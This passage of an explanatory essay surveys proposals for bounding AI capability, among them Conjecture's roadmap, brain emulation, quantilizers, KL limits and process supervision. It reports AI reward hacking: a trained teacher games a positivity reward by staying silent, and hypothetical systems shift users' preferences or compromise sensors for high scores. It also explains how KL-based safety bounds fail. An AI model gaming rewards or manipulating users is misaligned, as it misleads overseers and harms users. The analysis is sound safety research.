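A later task might be to make torches, which require coal and sticks. The model can then write a short function that calls the stored coal-mining function, and longer programs can in turn call the torch function. The critic also detects impossible tasks. *VoyagerVision* gives the example of making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time.

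Voyager learns by adding programs to the library, without further training of GPT-4. Wang and colleagues found that it discovered significantly more new items than the systems they compared it with. They also moved a finished library into a new Minecraft world, where Voyager used it to solve unfamiliar tasks from scratch while other methods struggled.

Later tests were more mixed. *Odyssey* (2024), which introduced a different Minecraft agent and skill library, includes results for Voyager on eight long-term planning tasks. Voyager succeeded in 16 of 24 attempts, three per task, and failed all three attempts at one task. With Odyssey's library, the success rate at obtaining a diamond rose from 21.7% after five minutes to 92.5% after ten. The Odyssey agent could outperform Voyager even when it ran on MineMA-8B, a small model fine-tuned for the game.

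This supports Leahy and Alfour's view that a system can gain a lot of ability from readable code without a larger network. It also means that any bound on the system has to cover the library as well as the network, because a weak model with a good library can do better than expected for its size.

### Can people inspect and limit the library?

Leahy and Alfour called a system like Voyager a "crystalline learning system", because it stores what it learns as separate pieces of code. The network never acts on the game directly. They imagined a general version that would operate the keyboard and mouse of an ordinary computer, and conceded that it would be quite unsafe by default, with no bound on what it might learn or do. They thought bounding it would take little work, since its skills are ordinary programs. People could read a program before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, or study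 the record afterwards. They could also write the skills themselves.

They also suggested measuring complexity automatically. The best-known measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of points where a program chooses between paths, plus one. A function with one loop and two "if" statements scores 4. A developer could reject any new skill that scores above, say, 10 and ask for a simpler version.

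Such a rule would make each skill easier to read, but it wouldn't measure harm. A one-line program that erases a disk scores 1. Short, simple skills can also combine into a complicated program. If a skill calls ten others in turn and each of those can run in four ways, the combination can run in 4¹⁰ ways, just over a million.

Limiting the available commands gives a firmer bound. If skills can use only Minecraft commands, none of them can send an email, however capable the model that wrote them, and nobody has to test every program to know this. But the limit comes from the software around the model, and it disappears in the version with a keyboard and mouse, which can do nearly anything a person at the computer can do. People would then have to rely on reading the programs.

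Reading the programs is practical only if the library stays well organized, and Voyager's did not. Leahy and Alfour looked at the skills from one run and found sensible ones such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", followed by "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would write one mining function and let the caller specify the ore, tool and quantity. With several near-copies, a reviewer has to read each one and check which ones other programs use, and fixing a mistake in one leaves it in the others.

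Voyager's selection rule probably contributes to this. It adds a function to the library if the function completes its task, so a third near-copy is as acceptable as a well-designed general function. Leahy and Alfour regarded the decay of such libraries as the main problem that phase three had to solve. They proposed better type systems (rules that catch certain mistakes before a program runs), debuggers that can step backwards, and tools that examine the network to explain a bad response. Conjecture had built some of these tools for its own use, but the roadmap contains no measurements of whether they kept a library readable as it grew.

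### Teaching a model selected knowledge

Some abilities don't fit into short programs. A writing style is hard to specify in code, and some tasks must be done too quickly for a long series of steps. In the fourth phase, vertical scaling, Conjecture planned to make the underlying network better at such things while keeping track of what it learns.

Leahy and Alfour wanted a procedure they called deliberate teaching. A developer would add one piece of knowledge, check that the model had learned it, see how the addition affected the model's other behaviour, and undo the change if the model had also learned something unwanted. For example, a model trained on programmers' comments to improve its coding might also learn some human psychology.

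This works poorly with a model already pretrained on a huge body of text, because nobody knows everything it has learned. Leahy and Alfour therefore proposed "empty language models", which would first learn patterns without facts. Developers would then add the facts they needed one at a time, recording the information that went in and the generalisations the model drew from it. Leahy and Alfour called this "cognitive provenance".

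A complete record of this kind could help developers bound the network's capabilities, since they would know what it had learned and could work out what it lacked. But Leahy and Alfour did not explain how anyone would detect every generalisation, and they called the research highly speculative. The patterns themselves are also a problem, because skill at planning or deduction is a pattern rather than a fact, and an empty model with such skills could be very capable once someone supplied it with information.

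Conjecture could not afford to build an empty model, so it worked on fine-tuning existing models instead, aiming to predict how a model would generalise from a chosen set of facts and instructions. In the comments under the roadmap, a reader suggested the real obstacle was a lack of theory. Leahy replied that he lacked the computers and staff even to begin research on pretraining, and that he needed experiments before theory became the main obstacle. In response, a reader questioned the need for large experiments and thought a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make progress.

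### Language models that look facts up

University researchers have since tried a related idea at small scale. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn during pretraining to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. An annotating model first extracts facts about particular people, places and things from the training text. From a sentence about the physicist Lise Meitner, it might extract "Lise Meitner, birthplace, Vienna". The training text then contains a database query just before "Vienna", and the usual training loss leaves out the retrieved words. This trains the model to make the right query and to continue sensibly from the answer, but not directly to predict "Vienna". The resulting models were more accurate about facts than ordinary models and did about as well on tests of language understanding.

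The entries had to fit a pattern of subject, relation and object, and a small error in the wording of a query could make the query fail. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both limitations. Its store holds short passages of any form, each with a vector (a list of numbers) as its key. When the model produces a marker that opens a fact, the system uses the model's internal state at that point as the query, finds the closest key, and inserts the matching passage into the text.

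The model learns to make good queries from questions that a second annotating model writes for each fact. Let f be the vector at the place where a fact belongs and q the vector for the question that the fact answers. Training lowers

−log [exp(f · q / τ) / Σₖ exp(f · qₖ / τ)]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch and the constant τ controls how sharply the formula separates near matches from distant ones. This pulls f towards its own question and away from the others. The team averaged this with the same calculation in the opposite direction, from questions to facts, and added the result to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.25.

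Feldman and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same collection of Wikipedia text, about 3 billion tokens, so the two are easy to compare:

| | Earlier design | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a fact | subject, relation, object | any short passage |
| Query | readable text | vector |
| Entries from Wikipedia | about 145 million | about 240 million |

The networks had 135 million or 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In a larger experiment, the team trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web text and expanded the store to about 2.2 billion entries. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. At both sizes, Co-LMLM had lower perplexity than an ordinary model trained on the same text. The 360-million-parameter version also beat a published model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of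 short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The last comparison is less surprising given that the small model could look up answers in a store with hundreds of millions of entries or more, while the larger models presumably answered from memory. The main perplexity test also suited the design, because it used 1,000 Simple English Wikipedia articles, and the store probably contained most of their facts.

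Still, the experiments show that a model can do well while much of its factual knowledge is in a store that people can read and edit. Training the larger version took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what Google used for PaLM, which gives some support to the reader who thought small experiments could make progress.

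These models still store some facts in their parameters, however, because anything the annotating model fails to mark goes there as usual. Even a marked fact remains in the text that the model being trained reads as it learns to predict later words. If someone deletes an entry from the store, someone else can put it back or connect a different store. And Feldman and colleagues trained small models, so their results don't establish whether the separation would hold in a network large enough to reconstruct a missing fact from related ones.

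### The last phase and its critics

The fifth phase was cognitive emulation itself. Leahy and Alfour wanted programs that solve problems as people do. Their main example was mathematics, where researchers pass on many tricks for finding proofs by word of mouth. One milestone would be turning such intuitions into parts that other programs can reuse. Experts would teach the system through repeated exchanges and understand their own subject better as a result.

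The roadmap gives very little detail on how any of this would work. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had much more to say about human cognition and how to achieve it, but it would have to wait. The phase that most needed a new argument for a capability bound is also the least detailed. Leahy said in the comments that he was most confident about the first three phases.

One reader objected that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, and could do the same with cognitive emulation. Leahy replied that a developer who does this is no longer following the plan, but admitted that this was not an interesting answer. His main answer was that choosing illegible systems is a political decision, so preventing it is a governance problem. The reader thought this a bad place to rely on governance, because the line between legible and illegible is blurry and the incentive to cross it is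 huge. The plan would need legible systems to be roughly competitive, and governments to be willing to slow down AI so that its failures can be explained.

The limited memory models contain a small example of what the reader feared. The earlier design wrote its queries in text that people could read. Feldman and colleagues replaced the text with vectors, which improved the results but removed a step that people could check. The loss was modest because the retrieved passages are still readable, but it came from a team that valued transparency and was making an ordinary effort to improve performance.

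Leahy and Alfour did give a reason why governments might insist on readable code. If a Facebook programmer wrote a line that made posts by an ethnic minority 10% less prominent, a court could find the line and the person responsible. When a trained network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm. This is a good argument for requiring readable code for some decisions that affect people's rights. It is less likely to persuade a company or country that expects a decisive advantage from a system nobody understands.

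The same reader also worried that Conjecture was leaving the hard part until last. The reader argued that researchers can easily make simple systems legible without learning anything about a system capable enough to modify itself. Such a system might keep its original goals or change them, and researchers couldn't tell which from a well-organised library of small programs. Leahy replied that he hoped to make these problems irrelevant by not building such systems. If developers can't ensure that a system will behave properly, he said, they can build a different one for which they can. He described the plan as a way to stay below AGI rather than to build it safely. More speculatively, he expected questions about an AI's goals to become ordinary engineering questions once people understood the mechanisms, much as someone who could construct an animal from its cells would not need psychology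 to predict its behaviour.

Leahy's first answer is reasonable for a plan meant to avoid dangerous systems, but it requires developers to notice when they are getting close to one. Readable code helps them notice only to the extent that the danger is in the code and not in the network it calls.

Another reader had hoped that Conjecture would use the approach to make AI agents whose written reasoning people could trust, and feared that other companies would build AGI before the full plan was finished. Leahy agreed that the technical work would be pointless unless something stopped reckless developers. He called the plan an engineering compromise and the minimum needed to do the science properly. He said he would do something very different if he had an unlimited budget and 200 years.

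### The end of Conjecture

Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. In August 2026 Conjecture's website still listed the December 2024 roadmap as its latest article.

A company can close for many reasons, so the closure is only weak evidence about the design.

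## Imitating people: brain emulation, learned imitators and limited optimisation

Conjecture wanted to write human reasoning down as readable programs. Developers can also base a capability limit on human abilities without understanding how people think. They could copy a brain, train a model to predict what people do, or let a system search for good actions while keeping it close to what a person might have done. In each case, the argument for a capability bound is that the system gets its abilities from people and so should not go far beyond what people can do.

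### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap for copying a particular person's brain into software, based on a workshop held in Oxford in 2007. The work has three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them in enough detail to show the connections between neurons. Workshop participants mostly thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
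2. Translation. Software traces each neuron through the images, identifies its type and connections, estimates its electrical and chemical properties, and builds a model from the results.
3. Simulation. A computer runs the model together with a simulated body and surroundings, so that the model has something to perceive and act on.

The builders of a brain emulation would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to know why the parts, arranged that way, produce intelligence.

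The plan assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, small-scale events stop affecting larger ones. Computers have this property, because someone can predict the result of a calculation from the bits in memory without tracking the electric currents. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible. Most workshop participants expected the level to lie between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell.

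If emulation works, an emulated chemist should know about as much chemistry as the original did when scanned, because the same processes produce the answers. This is a reason to expect a limit even on tasks that nobody has tested. But as with Conjecture's systems, the owner could run many copies at high speed. The limit also applies only to a faithful copy, and the owner could add neurons or adjust connections, keeping whatever changes improved the results. Since nobody has to understand the model to run it, an inspector would have trouble working out what such changes had done.

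*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes one hope for the technology, that it could scale trusted human cognition during a critical period. The trust would have to come from knowing the person being emulated. An emulation would keep that person's conscience and fear of punishment, which Conjecture expected to leave out. It would therefore fit better into institutions designed for people, but it would also keep any ambition or resentment the person had.

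Another problem could arise before anyone finished an emulation, because partial results could be useful for building other kinds of AI, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected. A developer who learned from brain scans how the cortex learns could build a much larger network on the same principle. That network would not be a copy of a person, so it would not be limited to a person's abilities.

### How far the work has got

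Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed progress in five species:

| | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | complete | about 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | whole brain imaged, checking under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | complete | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | about a million, or 1% |
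| Human | 1 cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully checked | tiny regions, in clinical settings |

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it usually lacks the molecular detail that determines how strongly they affect each other. Researchers can fill some of the gap by recording activity in the same animal before they scan its brain, but such paired data are very rare. Even with paired data, several models may fit the recordings equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons and see what changes. Most models also leave out the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole circuits.

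The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original roundworm project to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of the report's authors, describes a path to mapping a mouse brain that he thinks would take about five years and $100 million. He contrasts this with a 2023 estimate that put the cost of human proofreading alone at $7–21 billion.

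Claims of finished emulations have gone further than this work supports. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly by connecting a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* explains that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body. Neuroscientists quoted in Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) thought the company's blog post gave too little detail to support the claim.

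That September, after the release of a wiring map for the male fly, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration, of a fly playing a rhythm game, made little use of what the fly was supposed to be seeing, and its creator had said that it was overtrained on a single song and failed on others.

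Larger simulations exist, but they are not copies of individuals. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its developers built it from databases of cell types and connections. The simulation shows that computers can handle models of this size, but not whether anyone can scan a particular mouse and recover what that mouse had learned.

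Schons thinks the first human emulation will likely come within the next few decades. He took up the subject mainly because he hoped emulation would reduce the risks of advanced AI, but he has become less sure of that because AI is developing so quickly. The argument for a human-level bound is stronger for emulation than for any other design based on copying people, but emulation will probably arrive too late to replace the standard recipe in the near future.

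### From brains to records of behaviour

A cheaper option is to train a model on data about people without simulating their neurons. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to create a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Part of the data will come from functional MRI, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too imprecise for emulation because it can't resolve individual neurons. The twin would therefore be a learned predictor of brain activity.

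Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by reproducing the internal processes that cause them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

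A perfect imitator would succeed exactly as often as the person it copied, but real imitators learn from a limited set of situations, so this bound on capability may not hold in new ones. They also usually learn from many people. A language model trained on the writing of chemists and lawyers can answer questions in both fields, although few of the writers could.

### Imitators that beat the people they copy

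An imitator can also outperform everyone in its training data at a single skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in online chess games whose players were all rated below a ceiling. The models trained with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500 when set to choose their most probable moves. A player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against a player rated 1000, according to the usual rating formula.

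The improvement comes from a setting called temperature, τ. The model gives each move a probability p, and the program that picks the move replaces it with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose the players in the data find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise split evenly between two mistakes. A faithful imitator gives the three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and τ = 1 leaves these unchanged. At τ = 0.5 it plays the best move 82% of the time, at τ = 0.25 98% of the time, and as τ approaches zero it almost never makes either mistake. The effect is like a majority vote among players who err in different ways.

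If most of the players fall into the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall into it every time. The vote also adds little when the players are alike. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of diversity in its data. Such an imitator therefore still has a ceiling, set by the crowd's most common choice in each position, but nobody can work out that ceiling from the players' ratings. Whoever runs the model can also get the gain of about 500 points by changing a setting, without new training.

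### Quantilizers

Developers usually want more from a system than good imitation. They could let it choose whichever action scores highest on some measure of success, but that puts anything the measure leaves out at risk. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The post announced a paper by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that proposed a more limited kind of optimiser called a quantilizer.

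A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, where γ(a) is the probability that a reference actor, such as a trusted person, would take action a in the current situation. It ranks the possible actions by expected score, keeps the best ones up to a total base probability of q, and picks among them at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.01, the result is roughly the best of 100 attempts by the person, and with q = 1, the system imitates the person.

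The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Each action that the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as probable as before, and all others drop to zero. (An action on the boundary may count in part.) Its probabilities Q therefore satisfy Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm done by an action, which can be any number from zero up. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

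The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the person acted. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to define c or even think of the harm in advance. No other rule with the same guarantee can do better on the measure of success. If only one action a causes the harm, the guarantee caps that action's probability at γ(a)/q. Any action could be the harmful one, so every action has such a cap. A quantilizer does as well as these caps allow, because it raises the highest-scoring action's probability to its cap, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

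The same inequality also bounds capability if c(a) is 1 when an action succeeds at some task and 0 when it fails. A quantilizer then succeeds at most 1/q times as often as the person. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a working cyberattack in one attempt, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose each of a person's choices carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. With q = 0.01, the risk per choice is at most one in 10,000. Over 1,000 choices, it can add up to about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the person. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day would soon exceed an acceptable level of total risk.

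Even the 10% figure assumes that the person's risk would stay at one in a million in every situation that the system's earlier choices create. A disaster might take five steps in a row, each of which a person would take with probability 1%. The person would complete the sequence once in ten billion times. If each step happens to score best at its stage, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will take all five for certain. The developer can prevent this by applying the method once to whole plans instead of to each step, which limits the risk to one in 100 million. But the system then chooses the best of about 100 plans overall, rather than the best of 100 options at every step.

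A quantilizer's safety guarantee also weakens as problems get harder. If a person has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, a quantilizer needs a q of about p to solve it reliably. If the person's risk of disaster is r, the guaranteed limit on the quantilizer's risk is then r/p. For a task that a person manages once in 1,000 attempts, with a disaster risk of one in a million, that limit is one in 1,000. For a task that a person would manage once in a billion attempts, with the same disaster risk, the limit would be 1,000, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks that people can already do occasionally.

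### Keeping a trained model close to its starting point

The standard recipe's penalty for drift, β · KL(π ‖ π₀), similarly keeps a model near its earlier probabilities π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the penalty's effect. Adding a term λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative for each reply y to zero, gives

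R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Training reweights the original distribution towards high rewards. With β = 0.1, the probability of a reply that earns a reward of 1, relative to one that earns 0, increases by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Developers can also set a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the original model, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the new model always chooses from a set of behaviours that had total probability p under the original, the divergence is at least log(1/p) nats. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, it is 4.6 nats. A limit of 10 nats allows the new model to always do something that the original would do once in 22,000 times, and a limit of 20 nats allows the same for something the original would do once in 485 million times.

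The base distribution in these methods is meant to describe a trusted person. In practice it comes from a model trained to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitution can defeat the purpose. Training makes an imitator give reasonable probability to whatever the person does, but puts little pressure on it to give exactly zero to things the person never does. Suppose an accountant would never send the firm's money to a stranger, but an imitator of the accountant gives this a probability of one in 10,000. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on the imitator might send the money 1% of the time, while one based on the accountant never would.

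### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved that more data would not reliably fix this, at least for an idealised imitator known as Solomonoff induction. It covers every computer program that could predict the person's behaviour and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It adjusts the weights as data on the person's behaviour comes in.

Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the arrival of the first email in Welsh. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that describes x, and U for the measure of success. The theorem states that once E happens, a policy exists that scores above any chosen target v short of the maximum, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a constant multiple of

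d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ)

where d is a small constant and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. If the event and the measure of success are simple to describe, the budget needed to pursue near-maximal success can be small.

The proof pairs hypotheses. For every program that predicts the person's behaviour, another makes identical predictions until E occurs and then predicts that the person will pursue U by any means available. The second program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the switch. No past observation can distinguish the two, because E has never happened. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must keep giving the second program about a millionth of the weight of the first. An optimiser can then start pursuing U once E occurs, which adds about 14 nats to its divergence from the imitator, and continuing to pursue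 U adds nothing further.

As training data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened. But Cohen and colleagues also proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous driving datasets.

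### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a system trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side. A second, smaller model judged how positive the student's replies were, and the trained system earned more reward for more positive replies. A KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation limited how far the trained system could move from how Mixtral would write the teacher.

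With a budget of 20 nats, the system learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the student tended to be silent when the teacher was. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, because the original Mixtral also predicted more silence once both sides had been silent for a few turns. With 10 nats, the system did this less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

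Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student. If they are right, the system moved more than 10 nats away from real people while staying within 10 nats of the imitator. They also found that the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose in longer conversations, even though the limit allowed less divergence per word. A limit that allows little divergence per word can therefore still allow a large change in behaviour over a whole conversation.

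The bound depends on the assumption that an optimiser kept close to an imitator will behave like a human, and in the experiment it did not. The experiment doesn't show an optimiser exceeding human ability, because a silent teacher is less capable than a human one. The theorem covers that more dangerous case, but it relies on an imitator that no computer could run. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their experiment did not test the claim that near-optimal strategies tend to be simple.

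### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the chance of an action at 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator uses zero. Its probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and it hands the remaining share of decisions to a human.

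If the set contains the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any system within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and it can never do something the person would certainly not do. The guarantee for quantilizers also carries over, because a cap of 1/q times the imitator's probability is at least as strict as the same cap applied to the person's.

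The system sometimes has to stop and wait for a person's help. These requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same thing. They also expect a successful version to be "decently-superhuman", so even their remedy, which is meant to rule out things people would never do, does not limit the system to human-level skill.

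### Does matching behaviour mean matching reasoning?

These problems would matter less if a model that predicts people well had also learned to think as they do. It might then keep human limits in new situations, as an emulation would. The most ambitious test so far is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's language model with 70 billion parameters, on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments. The data included over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants, in tasks from gambling games to memory tests.

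In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the psychologists' models and 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice a person actually made. Centaur also did well when the team changed a task's story or structure, and on some kinds of task missing from its training data. Fine-tuning also made its internal activity better at predicting brain scans, although the fine-tuning data covered only behaviour.

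Critics soon found cases in which Centaur does not behave like a person. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur repeated up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people can repeat about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often kept making the choices that participants had made in the original experiments. It had apparently learned to predict some choices from patterns in the data without using the instructions.

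Neither result makes Centaur a bad predictor in the kinds of experiment it was trained on, and its success with altered tasks is evidence that it learned more than a list of answers. But its ability to copy a long string of digits is the more serious problem for a capability bound. Fine-tuning changed how Llama answers questions in psychology experiments by training a small set of added parameters, and left the original 70 billion in place. The copying ability remained, and a test outside the training data revealed it.

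## Rewarding steps a person can follow

Developers can keep a system within what people understand without making it imitate them. They can let it look for its own solutions and reward each step only if a person judges it sensible. This is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which rewards only the final result.

Outcome supervision can produce strategies that nobody anticipated. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and recognised as brilliant after the game. Go has a perfect measure of success, so a strange move that wins is a good move, but most tasks have only a rough measure. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction. The assistant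 might raise its score by gradually shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rated each action separately, a later change in their preferences would not affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not favour actions that shift preferences.

### Dividing a question into parts

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the general case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. One practical argument was that nobody can train a system on the results of thirty-year forecasts or most policy decisions, because the results arrive too late. Outcome supervision would therefore improve AI fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, where data arrive within minutes.

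Their other reason was safety. A capable enough system will get high scores by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the task. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought developers could avoid this if they understood each component's job and had good arguments that the component would do it. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules.

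The method depends on factored cognition, which means dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would help them. One component searches for studies. For each study, a second component checks whether the participants resemble the person asking, and a third rates the risk of bias. An ordinary program discards the studies that fail either check, and a last component summarises the rest. Developers train each component on human examples or ratings of its own task, not on whether the final advice turned out to be right.

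In a system like this, the text that passes between components determines the answer. Conjecture's readable records had the same appeal. But dividing a system into parts does not guarantee that a person can interpret them if developers then train the whole system end to end. Ought cited MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi, as a warning. One of its networks looks like a world model, but DeepMind trained all the networks together to maximise reward, so that network need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret.

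### A person who consults copies of themselves

Ought credited its ideas mainly to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Christiano's idealised form of factored cognition is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a question and may send smaller questions to perfect copies of themselves. Each copy sees only the question it receives, has the same time limit, and may consult further copies.

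If everyone asks ten questions and the delegation stops after four rounds, the answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people. At an hour each, that is more than five years of full-time work. Two more rounds bring the total to over 500 years. Since nobody can copy a person, a developer would train a model to imitate the person's answers, give the person that model as an assistant, and then train a new model to imitate the assisted person.

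HCH has a limit, because every step in it is something the person could do in an hour. Some problems may require months of immersion before anyone has the right idea, and no one knows how many problems can be divided into hour-long pieces. For those that can, the limit is far above an individual's ability. Leahy gives the example of a computer that no single person could have designed.

Ought conceded that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system's score on any one measure. Computer vision and language processing had both started with structured systems and moved to end-to-end ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system could protect its structure by having one component review proposed changes and reject any that blurred the components' roles. A commenter on Ought's post doubted that the people running the system would want such a reviewer, since they would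 be under strong pressure to improve results. The commenter thought cost was a better reason to keep components separate, because a developer could train one vision module and use it in many kinds of robot. Another commenter thought it plausible that scarce human supervision should go into specifying outcomes better.

### Early tests on mathematics

The first experiments compared the two kinds of supervision on mathematics problems, where people can check both answers and steps. Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and a set of primary-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they had the model write many solutions and trained it on those with the right final answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate step-by-step human solutions. People then checked the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers.

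The team also trained reward models to pick the best of 96 attempts. For one of the reward models, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

| Training | How the team picked from 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
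| Process | reward model trained on marked steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar answers but different reasoning. One outcome-trained model correctly worked out how many face masks a character uses in two days, but its reasoning included "there are 2 days in a day". The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes both raters saw would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting any mistake either saw would raise it to 31.7%.

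A less expected result was that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it was easier for the model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warned against assuming the same outside mathematics. Bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer in mathematics, but manipulating users can be a good way to get high ratings from them.

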